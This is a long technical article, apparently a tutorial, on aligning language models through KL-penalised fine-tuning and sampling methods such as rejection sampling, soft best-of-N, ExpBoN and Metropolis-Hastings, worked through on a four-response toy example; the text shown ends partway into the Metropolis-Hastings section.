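# Aligning language models by sampling: rejection sampling, best-of-N and Markov chain Monte Carlo as alternatives to fine-tuning

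## Language models, reward models and fine-tuning on preferences

Aligning a language model means getting its responses to match what people want. The standard method is fine-tuning, in which developers collect judgements of responses and use them to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Rejection sampling, best-of-N and Markov chain Monte Carlo instead leave the weights unchanged. When a prompt arrives, a program draws several responses from the model, scores them and returns one that scored well, or runs a more elaborate version of this procedure.

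*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives two models' replies to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model trained only to continue text, names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B is the same Llama model after further training, partly on preference data. Its reply begins "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006", adds the dates of his two terms, and stops.

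Suppose someone samples sixteen continuations of the prompt from Llama without changing its weights. Most will probably ramble, but one or two may name Bush and stop, since text on the internet sometimes does that too. A separate scoring model rates all sixteen, and the user sees only the top one, which could be very close to Tülu's sentence. This method takes sixteen generations for every prompt, whereas fine-tuning takes a lot of work only once, and it fails if none of the sixteen is any good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a scoring model used this way as a reranker, whereas fine-tuning would use it as a training objective.

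### A distribution over whole responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "learning" might be one token, or "learn" followed by "-ing". Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, according to Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. Multiplying these next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x:

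π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The last token is a special end marker, so the product includes the probability of stopping at that point. A response whose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.27.

To draw a response, a program picks the first token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, appends it to the prompt, has the model compute probabilities for the next token, and repeats this until it draws the end marker. The response in the example appears in about 27 of every 100 draws. Developers often adjust the probabilities when sampling. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely at each step, and Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as a common range when collecting responses for further training. A plain draw from the model means temperature 1 with no tokens excluded.

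Anyone with the model's weights can sample from this distribution and compute the probability of any particular response. But there are too many responses to list, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰² strings of twenty tokens. Any quantity that requires a sum over all responses therefore has to be estimated from samples.

Pretraining sets the weights so that this distribution fits a huge body of text, which for Llama 3 was more than 15 trillion tokens. Internet text contains insults, private information and falsehoods, and a model that imitates the text well will reproduce them, as Korbak (2024) explains in *Aligning language models with human preferences*. Developers usually start to correct this with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on good example answers. It teaches the question-and-answer format, but good examples are expensive, and for qualities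 like tone or harmlessness there may be no single correct answer. Liu and colleagues note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

A sampler can draw from a model that is only pretrained or from one that is already instruction-tuned. This frozen model is the reference model, which many papers call the base model.

### From comparisons to a reward model

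Liu and colleagues' running example is a typical comparison from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. A participant asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer.

A reward model turns many such pairs into a function r(x, y) that gives any response a numerical score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a strength, exp(r), and the probability that a judge picks it over a rival is its share of the two strengths:

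P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If two responses score 2 and 1, the judge prefers the higher-scoring one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the judge perceives each response's reward plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. The model therefore allows a judge to choose the worse response occasionally.

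The reward model is normally a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, the score r. Training minimises −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower, which leads to a larger update to the weights. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning on its own, and the comparisons don't determine how scores for different prompts relate.

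This score is a proxy reward. The true reward is the quality that developers want the score to measure, and there are several reasons to expect the two to differ, one of which is that people disagree. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators firmly prefer short answers and 40 firmly prefer long ones. Bradley-Terry fits a gap of ln(60/40), about 0.41, in favour of short answers. It would fit the same gap if all 100 annotators only slightly preferred short answers, each choosing them 60% of the time. The standard method assumes that a single preference mechanism produces all the labels. When that assumption fails, Liu and colleagues consider it unsettled whether the target should be an average, a separate score for each group, or something more personal. A single score also imposes a consistent ranking, so it cannot reproduce the preferences of people who prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P.

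The other reasons concern how the data are collected. Annotators judge in a controlled setting, and their verdicts may not match what users want later. They also compare only a small sample of the responses a model could produce. Liu and colleagues write the true reward as the proxy plus an error term, and point out that a small average error is not enough, because a procedure that selects for high scores will tend to find responses that the reward model overrates. Lambert's examples of such responses are long, confident-sounding answers that help no more than short ones, and repeated rare tokens that happen to raise the score. Fine-tuning and sampling are both vulnerable to this problem, which is called over-optimisation when the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls.

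Mathematics and programming are partly an exception, because a program can often check the answer or run the code, and that check can replace the learned score. The check is much less noisy than a human comparison, but it covers only what the program can verify.

### KL divergence

Tuning and selection both move the distribution of outputs away from the reference model's. The usual measure of how far is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution π and a reference distribution π_ref, it is

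KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) × ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

with the sum running over all responses y. Take a model that can only output "yes" or "no". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the new model gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. It would be zero if the two models agreed. Swapping their roles gives 0.511, so KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, although people in the field often call it one.

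The measure is most sensitive to outputs that the reference model hardly ever produces. If the reference probability of "yes" were 0.001 and the new model raised it to 0.5, the divergence would be 2.76, more than seven times the earlier figure. For real responses the sum has too many terms to compute, so developers estimate it by sampling responses from the new model and averaging the difference between the two models' log-probabilities.

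### Two ways of fine-tuning on preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against the reward model's scores. Developers start with a copy of the reference model, have it generate responses to a batch of prompts, and score them. They then adjust the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable, generate again with the altered model, and repeat. The quantity they maximise is

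average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the price of drifting from the reference model. At β = 0.5, the move from 0.5 to 0.9 in the yes/no example would cost 0.18 units of reward, so it would pay only if it raised the average score by more than that. Without the penalty, Liu and colleagues warn, the model may drift far from its starting point and exploit flaws in the reward model. The best-known algorithm for the weight updates is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the model; OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022. It is expensive, since it needs fresh responses throughout training and a second network to estimate future reward. The exact maximiser of the objective has a simple form, the tilted distribution, in which each response's reference probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results rescaled to sum to one. RLHF only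 approximates it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) goes after the same objective without a separate reward model and without generating responses during training. The paper that introduced it, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), runs the formula for the maximiser backwards. If a model π were the exact optimum for some reward, that reward would have to be β × ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so the shared term cancels, and the preference loss becomes a function of the language model's own probabilities:

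−ln σ( β × ln[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β × ln[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

Suppose that training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. With β = 1, the expression in the outer brackets is ln 4, and the implied probability of the human's choice is 80%. Training on stored pairs increases this probability. There is no explicit KL penalty; *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the constraint is implicit in the comparison with the reference model. A drawback is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. Lambert reports that in practice both probabilities often fall, with the rejected response's falling further. Some of the lost probability may go to responses that are not in the data.

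The 2023 paper reported that DPO matched or beat existing methods, including PPO, with almost no tuning of settings. Lambert cites several later comparisons, some using the same training data for both methods, in which reinforcement learning did slightly better. He still recommends that most practitioners start with DPO-style methods, because they are easy to run and the choice of data usually matters more than the choice of algorithm. By late 2026, preference tuning of either kind was one stage in a longer process that also included supervised fine-tuning and a growing amount of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

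### Four responses

A toy model with only four possible responses is small enough to work through by hand. The prompt is the one about the president in 2006. Response A names Bush and continues with unrelated text. Response B names Bush and adds one irrelevant fact. Response C is a full sentence with a clumsy ending. Response D is a full sentence that gives the dates in office and stops.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward |
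| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 |
| D | 0.05 | 3 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why alignment is necessary, since the reference model produces the highest-scoring response in only one draw out of twenty. Each step down the table adds 1 to the reward, so under the Bradley-Terry model a judge would prefer the response in the lower of two neighbouring rows 73% of the time. The table does not specify β. Its rewards are only proxies, so D may not be the response that would serve people best.

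## The target distribution: a reference model reweighted by reward

The four-response table leaves β open. For each positive value of β, exactly one distribution maximises the KL-penalised objective. This is the tilted distribution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π₀ is short for the reference model π_ref, and the sum runs over all responses to the prompt x. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over draws from the reference model, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Like any sum over all responses, Z has to be estimated in practice, but it cancels when one compares two responses:

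π*(y) / π*(y′) = π₀(y) / π₀(y′) × exp( (r(y) − r(y′)) / β )

Tilting multiplies the odds between two responses by a factor that depends only on the gap between their scores. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt therefore doesn't change the target distribution, so it doesn't matter that Bradley-Terry comparisons leave that constant undetermined. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

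### Why the penalised objective leads here

The proof starts from the divergence between any candidate distribution π and the tilted one (the prompt x is omitted to save space):

KL(π ‖ π*) = Σ π(y) × ln( π(y) / π*(y) )

Substituting the definition of π* gives

KL(π ‖ π*) = Σ π(y) × ln( π(y) × Z / (π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)) )

The logarithm splits into three parts. Since ln Z is the same for every response, it comes out of the sum:

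KL(π ‖ π*) = ln Z + Σ π(y) × ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) − (1/β) × Σ π(y) × r(y)

The first sum is KL(π ‖ π₀) and the second is the average reward under π. Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) = β × ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The left side is the RLHF objective. On the right, only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so the objective reaches its maximum, β × ln Z, when π equals π*. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) gave a similar proof in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, and noted that an earlier RLHF paper had mentioned the optimum without deriving it.

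The identity also applies in the realistic case where no setting of the network's weights reproduces π* exactly. Maximising the objective over the distributions the network can represent then means finding the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*). Fine-tuning and sampling therefore have the same target, π*. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to approximate it, while a sampler draws from π₀ and uses the rewards to correct the draws. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) proves that the output of one such sampler, a randomised version of best-of-N, converges to π* as the number of draws grows, provided that the rewards are bounded.

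### The four responses again

At β = 1, the factors exp(r) for responses A to D are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.500, 0.815, 1.108 and 1.004, which add up to Z = 3.428. Dividing each product by Z gives the β = 1 row below.

| β | A | B | C | D | Average reward | KL from reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.75 | 0 |
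| 10 | 0.462 | 0.306 | 0.169 | 0.062 | 0.83 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 1.76 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.264 | 0.649 | 2.55 | 1.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.946 | 2.94 | 2.72 |
| Limit at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3.00 |

As β grows, the target approaches the reference model, and as β shrinks, it approaches a model that always gives the highest-scoring response. If several responses tie for the top score, they share the probability in proportion to their probabilities under the reference model.

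At β = 1 the most likely response is C, even though D has a higher reward, because the reference model gives D a probability of only 5%. The objective's maximum is ln 3.428, or 1.232. The unchanged reference model scores 0.75. A model that always gave D, the response with the highest reward, would score 3 − ln 20, or about 0.004, which is worse than the reference model at this β.

### The Bayesian argument

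In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) use this result to argue that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for aligning language models. Without the penalty, they point out, the best possible policy (reinforcement learning's term for the distribution a model acts on) produces only the top-scoring response. With the penalty, the task becomes an inference problem in which the reference model is the prior, the factor exp(r/β) acts as evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior, the result of updating the prior on the evidence. Aligning a model then takes two steps, which they call modelling (choosing a target distribution) and inference (approximating it or sampling from it). RLHF does the inference by adjusting weights (statisticians call this variational inference), while rejection sampling and MCMC do it by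 drawing samples. Korbak and colleagues conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution.

Their appendix makes the Bayesian step explicit by introducing a yes-or-no variable O, meaning roughly "this is optimal", and setting P(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)). A probability can't exceed 1, so the reward must never be positive. In the four-response model, subtracting 3 from every score ensures this without changing the target. The probabilities of O = 1 are then 0.050, 0.135, 0.368 and 1, and a draw from the reference model has O = 1 with probability 0.171. Bayes' rule gives D a posterior probability of 0.05 × 1 / 0.171, or 0.293, as in the table.

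### Whether reward maximisation collapses the model

The claim about collapse is mathematically correct when a single response has the top score, but it needs amending when responses tie, as they always do when a program marks answers right or wrong. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a model producing the same correct answer every time and a model spreading its probability over all correct answers both earn the maximum reward of 1. Pure reward maximisation therefore permits collapse but doesn't require it.

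The claim also concerns the optimum, and training usually stops well before reaching it. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a training run on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with β = 0. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated, a pattern the lecture calls healthy.

Curves of reward and divergence can miss a loss of variety, though. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover on 10,000 problems in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. They used GRPO, a relative of PPO that judges each attempt against others at the same problem. With no divergence penalty (β = 0), training made the model succeed far more often on the first try. Given sixteen tries per problem, however, the model from before this training solved more problems.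 On one problem they examined closely, all sixteen of the GRPO model's attempts were identical. A strong penalty (β = 0.1) preserved more of the model's variety. So reward maximisation does seem to push a model towards collapse, but the 2022 paper's claim that collapse is unavoidable looks too strong.

### Where the likelihood comes from

In ordinary Bayesian inference the likelihood comes from a model of how the evidence arose, but here it is simply defined, by saying that a response is "optimal" with probability exp(r). The preference data don't imply this definition, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley describe exponentiating the reward as the standard approach among several. In his thesis, Korbak restates the evidence as the assumption that the model is optimal at trading off the prior against the reward. That assumption already contains the penalty that the Bayesian view was supposed to explain.

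One could try to derive the exponential from the Bradley-Terry model, in which exp(r) is a response's strength. Jiao and colleagues divide each strength by the sum of all strengths and call the result a human preference distribution. This assumes that people would choose among all possible responses by the same rule that describes their choices between two. If so, the target distribution at β = 1 is the distribution of a person's picks from a very long list of reference-model draws. But annotators only compared a few responses at a time, so the assumption is a big extrapolation.

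A better justification, in my view of the mathematics a sounder one, needs no likelihood at all.

Dymetman shows that, for any bounded reward, the tilted distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model among all distributions with the same average reward. In the four-response model, the target at β = 1 has an average reward of 1.76 and a divergence of 0.53. A mixture of the reference model and a model that always answers D can have the same average reward, but its divergence is 0.77. This result depends on measuring distance by KL divergence, and other measures, such as χ² divergence, lead to other targets.

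The choice of β is harder to defend. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues describe it as a hyperparameter "without a clear meaning". Dymetman gives an example with right-or-wrong rewards, where tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). To make 90% of answers correct, β must be about 0.228 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.455 if it is right half the time. If it is already right 90% of the time, no tilt is needed and β is infinite. The same β therefore gives different success rates for different models. Dymetman suggests choosing the success rate first, estimating the reference model's own rate from a batch of samples, and calculating β from the two.

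According to RLHF Book, the first paper to apply RLHF to language models similarly set a target KL divergence and used a controller to raise β when the model had drifted too far from the reference model and lower it when the model was too close. Each adjustment changed β by at most 2%. A target KL is easier to interpret than β, but somebody still has to choose it, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on such settings.

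They also mention that average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF training, which their view doesn't explain. The formula does produce this pattern when the tilt is weak. If V is the variance of the reward under the reference model, the average reward rises by about V/β and the divergence by about V/(2β²), so the gain is about √(2V × KL). In the four-response model, V is 0.79, so the predicted gain at β = 10 is 0.081, and the actual gain is 0.082. Real training runs don't have to pass through tilted distributions, so this is at most part of the explanation.

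### Hard filters

Some requirements are absolute. A developer may want a chatbot that never swears but otherwise talks as before. The natural target is then a hard filter,

π_b(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × b(y) / P(b = 1)

where b(y) is 1 for permitted text and 0 for forbidden text, and P(b = 1) is the reference model's chance of producing permitted text. (The 2022 paper prints b the wrong way round, as 1 for text that contains a curse, and Korbak's thesis repeats the slip. Taken literally, that formula describes a chatbot that always swears.)

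This is conditioning in the strict sense, with no reward to exponentiate and no β to choose. Suppose the filter forbids only response A. B, C and D then have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which keeps the reference model's 6:3:1 proportions. By contrast, the tilted distribution at β = 1 makes D more likely than B and still gives A a probability of about 15%. A tilt with a finite reward and a positive β never reduces a response's probability to exactly zero.

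The tilted distribution π* approaches the filtered distribution π_b when the reward is b and β goes to zero. With a reward of 1 for permitted text and 0 for A, π* gives A a probability of 0.27 at β = 1 and 0.007 at β = 0.2. Dymetman proves that KL(π_b ‖ π*) falls to zero in this limit, while KL(π* ‖ π_b) is infinite for every positive β, because π* always leaves some probability on text that the filter rules out. KL(π ‖ π_b) is also infinite for an ordinary language model π, which gives every string some probability, so RLHF, which minimizes this divergence, can't use π_b as its target. A sampler can, by drawing from the reference model and discarding forbidden responses until a permitted one appears.

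### Whether the target and the method are separable

Alignment can fail in modelling, because the target doesn't capture what people want, or in inference, because the method doesn't reach the target. Developers can check for the first failure before paying for a training run by sampling from the proposed target on a few prompts and reading the results. If accurate samples from π* are bad, training a model to match π* more closely won't help.

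The two steps are less independent in practice, as an experiment by Dymetman shows. The responses were the 27 possible strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a string had a reward of 1 if its first and last symbols matched. The trained model's probabilities for the last symbol depended only on the middle one, so it couldn't represent the filtered distribution. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. At very small β it misplaced about 67% of its probability relative to the filtered distribution, although the same kind of model could have misplaced only about 37%.

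Lowering β made more of the target's strings valid, but it also made the trained model a worse copy of the target. Even a model that could represent the filter exactly collapsed at small β, though starting training from a solution for a moderate β reduced the problem considerably. The example has only 27 strings, so it shows how the problem can arise but not how large it would be in a real language model. Still, a developer choosing β has to consider how the model will be trained.

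For a similar reason, a fine-tuned model isn't necessarily a posterior, even though π* can be described as one. The derivation doesn't establish the stronger hypothesis, due to Hubinger and colleagues, that models trained with RLHF in practice are best understood as conditioned versions of the original model, and Korbak distinguishes the two claims.

### Matching a distribution without reinforcement learning

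To show that good results come from matching the target distribution, Korbak, Perez and Buckley offer what they call a double dissociation. Reward maximisation degenerates without divergence minimisation, whereas divergence minimisation works well without reinforcement learning. Their main example of the latter is generative distributional control, which minimises KL(π* ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ π*), with a target that the developer specifies. The order matters because KL(π* ‖ π) becomes large if the model gives too little probability to any response that is likely under the target, while KL(π ‖ π*) mainly penalises responses that are unlikely under the target. Developers can also use the method for goals that no score for a single response can express, such as mentioning women in half of all outputs.

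Later results support this claim. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a theorem prover towards a hard filter, using a family of divergences that runs from one order to the other. Near the RLHF end, the prover solved about as many problems on its first try as one trained with reinforcement learning. Near the other end, it solved more problems within 256 tries than provers trained with any other method they tested. They had to limit the size of the updates to keep training stable near that end, and they tested only one model on one task.

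However, "without reinforcement learning" is a bit generous as a description, because the approach has a different objective but uses many of the same techniques. Minimising KL(π* ‖ π) requires an average over samples from the target, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) dismisses the approach for reasoning models because such sampling is intractable. Generative distributional control instead samples from the model being trained and weights each sample by the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the model. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues found that the resulting updates are as noisy as those of reinforcement learning, and improved them with a standard noise-reduction technique from that field.

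The other half of the dissociation now looks weaker, because training with β = 0 has become common on tasks with checkable answers. However, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising average reward, and describes the KL term as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. Overall, the evidence supports distribution matching as a workable way to align a model, but doesn't establish that reward maximisation contributes nothing.

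### One best answer

Korbak, Perez and Buckley maintain that even with a perfect reward, nobody would want a model that only produces the top response. Several researchers disputed this in an online discussion of the paper. One objected that the best action isn't random, so a model should usually give the output that looks best to it. If a user wants ten different drafts, the reward should include variety, and staying close to internet text is a strange way to get it. On this view, the penalty is useful in practice because it keeps the model exploring during training and slows the drift away from text that the reward model can judge accurately.

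A footnote in the paper raises part of this objection for translation and summarisation, where users may need only one good output. The paper's response is that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's most probable output is often poor. The second point doesn't address the objection, which is about the output with the highest reward, not the most probable one. In the four-response model, a user who wants one answer and trusts the scores should always get D, but a draw from the target at β = 1 gives the rambling response A about one time in seven.

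The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can trust the scores that far. Korbak argues that developers will never be certain they have the right reward function, and that human text carries a lot of implicit information about what people want. Staying close to human text may keep a model's behaviour understandable and stop it from finding strange ways to score well. This is a good reason to keep the model somewhat close to the reference model, but it doesn't single out the exponential form or any particular β.

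Critics also asked what happens when a model acts in an environment, for instance by sending queries to a search engine. A defender of the Bayesian view replied that the answer depends on whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of text, and granted that for a decision-maker, settling on the single best action in each situation may be exactly right. Unpredictable replies from the environment also create a technical difficulty. Suppose a query returns a useful page half the time. Reweighting whole transcripts by reward would raise that probability, but the model chooses only the query and can't control what comes back. The KL-penalised objective still has an optimum, but it is no longer the reference distribution over transcripts multiplied by exp(r/β). That formula applies when the model writes the whole response itself, or when the environment's replies are fully predictable.

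## Rejection sampling and resampling from independent draws

When the model writes the whole response itself, rejection sampling can draw from the tilted distribution π* exactly. John von Neumann published the method in 1951, and it needs only draws from the reference model π₀ and their scores. Let r_max be the highest reward that any response to the prompt can receive. The program repeats these steps:

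1. Draw a response y from π₀ and compute its reward r(y).
2. With probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), accept y and return it.
3. Otherwise discard y and go back to step 1.

Each pass draws and accepts a particular y with probability π₀(y) × exp((r(y) − r_max)/β). Summing over all responses gives the probability that a pass accepts any response, Z × exp(−r_max/β). Dividing the first probability by the second gives the probability of y given acceptance, π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, which is π*(y). Accepted draws therefore follow the target, and the program never has to compute Z.

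Rejection sampling needs an average of exp(r_max/β)/Z draws per accepted response, which is one over the acceptance rate. This is also the largest value of π*(y)/π₀(y), because that ratio equals exp(r(y)/β)/Z, which is largest when the reward is highest. In the four-response model at β = 1, the program accepts A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.050, 0.135, 0.368 and 1. It accepts 17% of draws overall, so it needs 5.9 draws on average, and 25 draws give a 99% chance of at least one acceptance.

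### Unknown maxima and rare responses

For right-or-wrong rewards, r_max is the reward for a right answer. A learned reward model can usually output any number, and nobody can search all possible responses for the highest score, so r_max is unknown. A developer could instead use a threshold R that is certain to be above r_max. The output is still exact, but the number of draws increases by a factor of exp((R − r_max)/β). With R = 5 instead of 3, the four-response model needs 43 draws at β = 1, 709 at β = 0.5 and about 56,000 at β = 0.25.

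Even with the right r_max, rejection sampling can need many draws when β is small. While the tilt is weak, Z is close to exp(average reward/β), so the number of draws is about exp((r_max − average reward)/β), and halving β squares it. As β shrinks further, the best responses come to dominate Z, and the number of draws levels off at one over the reference model's probability of giving a top-scoring response. That limit is 20 draws in the four-response model, but it could be enormous for real text.

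Rejection sampling can need many more draws when responses are long. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, point out that the largest ratio of target to proposal probability for a whole response can be exponential in its length even when the ratio for each token is small. Suppose the target makes one particular token twice as likely as the proposal does at every step. After twenty steps, the response made up of those tokens is 2²⁰ times as likely under the target, and rejection sampling needs about a million draws on average to accept one response.

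### Capping the ratio

The program can also set R below r_max and accept with probability min(1, exp((r(y) − R)/β)), so any score above R counts as R. This caps the importance weight π*(y)/π₀(y) at some value c, and the output distribution is proportional to the smaller of π*(y) and c × π₀(y). Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) call this quasi-rejection sampling in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*. They measure its error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of responses. The error is at most the target's probability of a response whose weight exceeds c.

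In the four-response model at β = 1, setting R = 2 affects only D. The average number of draws falls from 5.9 to 2.6, but D makes up 13% of the output instead of 29%. The total variation distance from the target is 0.16, below the bound of 0.29.

Eikema and colleagues first tried the method on a problem with a known answer, sampling from a Poisson distribution (a standard distribution for counts) with mean 11 by drawing from one with mean 10. The ratio of the first distribution to the second has no upper limit, which rules out exact rejection sampling. The capped sampler came within 0.0001 of the target while accepting a quarter of its draws. In later experiments they made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, write only text containing the word "Wikileaks". Some of the draws came from GPT-2 with a helpful prompt or from a fine-tuned copy. Such draws can be used as long as the acceptance test uses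 the ratio of the target to the distribution that produced them, known as the proposal. They could get as close to the target as they liked, but getting closer lowered the acceptance rate.

Block and Polyanskiy (2023) worked out how many draws are enough for a total variation error of ε in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*. Their sampler discards draws above the cap, so it loses the target's probability there. If the KL divergence from the target to the proposal is K, the target's probability above a cap c is at most roughly K/ln c. To get this bound below ε, ln c must be around K/ε, and the sampler then needs on the order of exp(K/ε) draws, ignoring constant factors, including one in the exponent. They also prove that for some pairs of distributions no selection rule can do much better.

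This is a worst-case figure. In the four-response model K is 0.53, so for ε = 0.1 the formula gives about 200 draws, although the exact sampler needs only 5.9 on average. KL divergence only weakly constrains very large importance weights, so the guarantee has to allow for them. The χ² divergence, which is one less than the average importance weight under the target, constrains them more tightly. It is 1.64 here, and the corresponding estimate, χ²/ε, is about 16 draws. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) builds on this analysis for a sampler whose target uses χ² divergence as its penalty.

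### Soft best-of-N

Rejection sampling takes an unpredictable number of draws. It is often more convenient to generate a fixed pool of M responses in parallel and choose one of them. Best-of-N takes the highest-scoring response, which generally doesn't give a sample from π*. Importance resampling instead picks response i with probability

exp(rᵢ/β) / (exp(r₁/β) + … + exp(r_M/β))

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses this rule under the name soft best-of-N. The rule requires neither r_max nor Z. With one draw it reproduces the reference model, and as M grows its output distribution converges to π*. If β goes to zero while M stays fixed, it becomes ordinary best-of-N.

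For any finite pool, the rule is biased towards the reference model. When D is in the pool, its large weight inflates the denominator, so the program picks D less often than it should. The paper proves that KL(π* ‖ output) is at most ln(1 + χ²/M), where χ² is the divergence from the previous section. For rewards between 0 and 1, a simpler bound is sinh²(1/(2β))/M. This is 0.27/M at β = 1 but about 5,500/M at β = 0.1, so a low β also requires a much larger pool here to keep the bound small.

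The paper's upper bound holds, but its lower bound, under which the KL divergence can't shrink faster than 1/M, is wrong. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis–Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, give a counterexample with two equally likely responses, one with twice the weight of the other, where the divergence shrinks as 4/(81M²).

### ExpBoN

An equivalent way to run soft best-of-N is to add random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each rᵢ/β and return the response with the highest total. *ExpBoN* (Liu, Wan and Gündüz, 2026) replaces the Gumbel noise with exponential noise of mean 1, which connects the rule to rejection sampling.

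Exponential noise exceeds a level t with probability exp(−t). A response's noisy score therefore reaches the threshold r_max/β with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), which is the acceptance probability in rejection sampling. Exponential noise is also memoryless, so how far a score exceeds the threshold doesn't depend on which response it belongs to. If any responses reach the threshold, the highest-scoring one is an exact draw from π*. If none do, the rule still returns a response, and only these cases cause errors. The rule therefore amounts to rejection sampling with a limited number of draws and a fallback, but it can be run without knowing r_max.

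With M draws and an acceptance rate of a, a share 1 − (1 − a)^M of the output follows π* exactly. In the four-response model with ten draws, that share is 85%. Liu and colleagues give an example, also with ten draws, in which the KL divergence from the target is 0.00036, compared with 0.0062 for soft best-of-N.

The error therefore shrinks exponentially in M, but slowly when the acceptance rate a is tiny. At an acceptance rate of one in a million, a thousand draws guarantee an exact sample only 0.1% of the time. The target also depends on the proxy reward, and Liu and colleagues warn that reaching it faster may not help if that reward is badly wrong.

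When an upper limit on the score is known, the program can go through the pool in random order and return the first response that meets the acceptance threshold. Stopping early in this way doesn't change the output distribution. Liu and colleagues used this method in a system where a small model drafts several versions of each reasoning step and a larger model helps score them. They had to clip part of the score to get an upper limit, which changes the target slightly. With sixteen drafts per step, early stopping reduced the estimated computation by 39% for one family of models and 45% for another. Accuracy stayed within 0.8 percentage points of the original system's.

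### Independence Metropolis-Hastings

Another way to use the pool is to go through it in order. The program starts with the first response as its current one, y. For each later response y′, it switches to y′ with probability

min(1, exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β))

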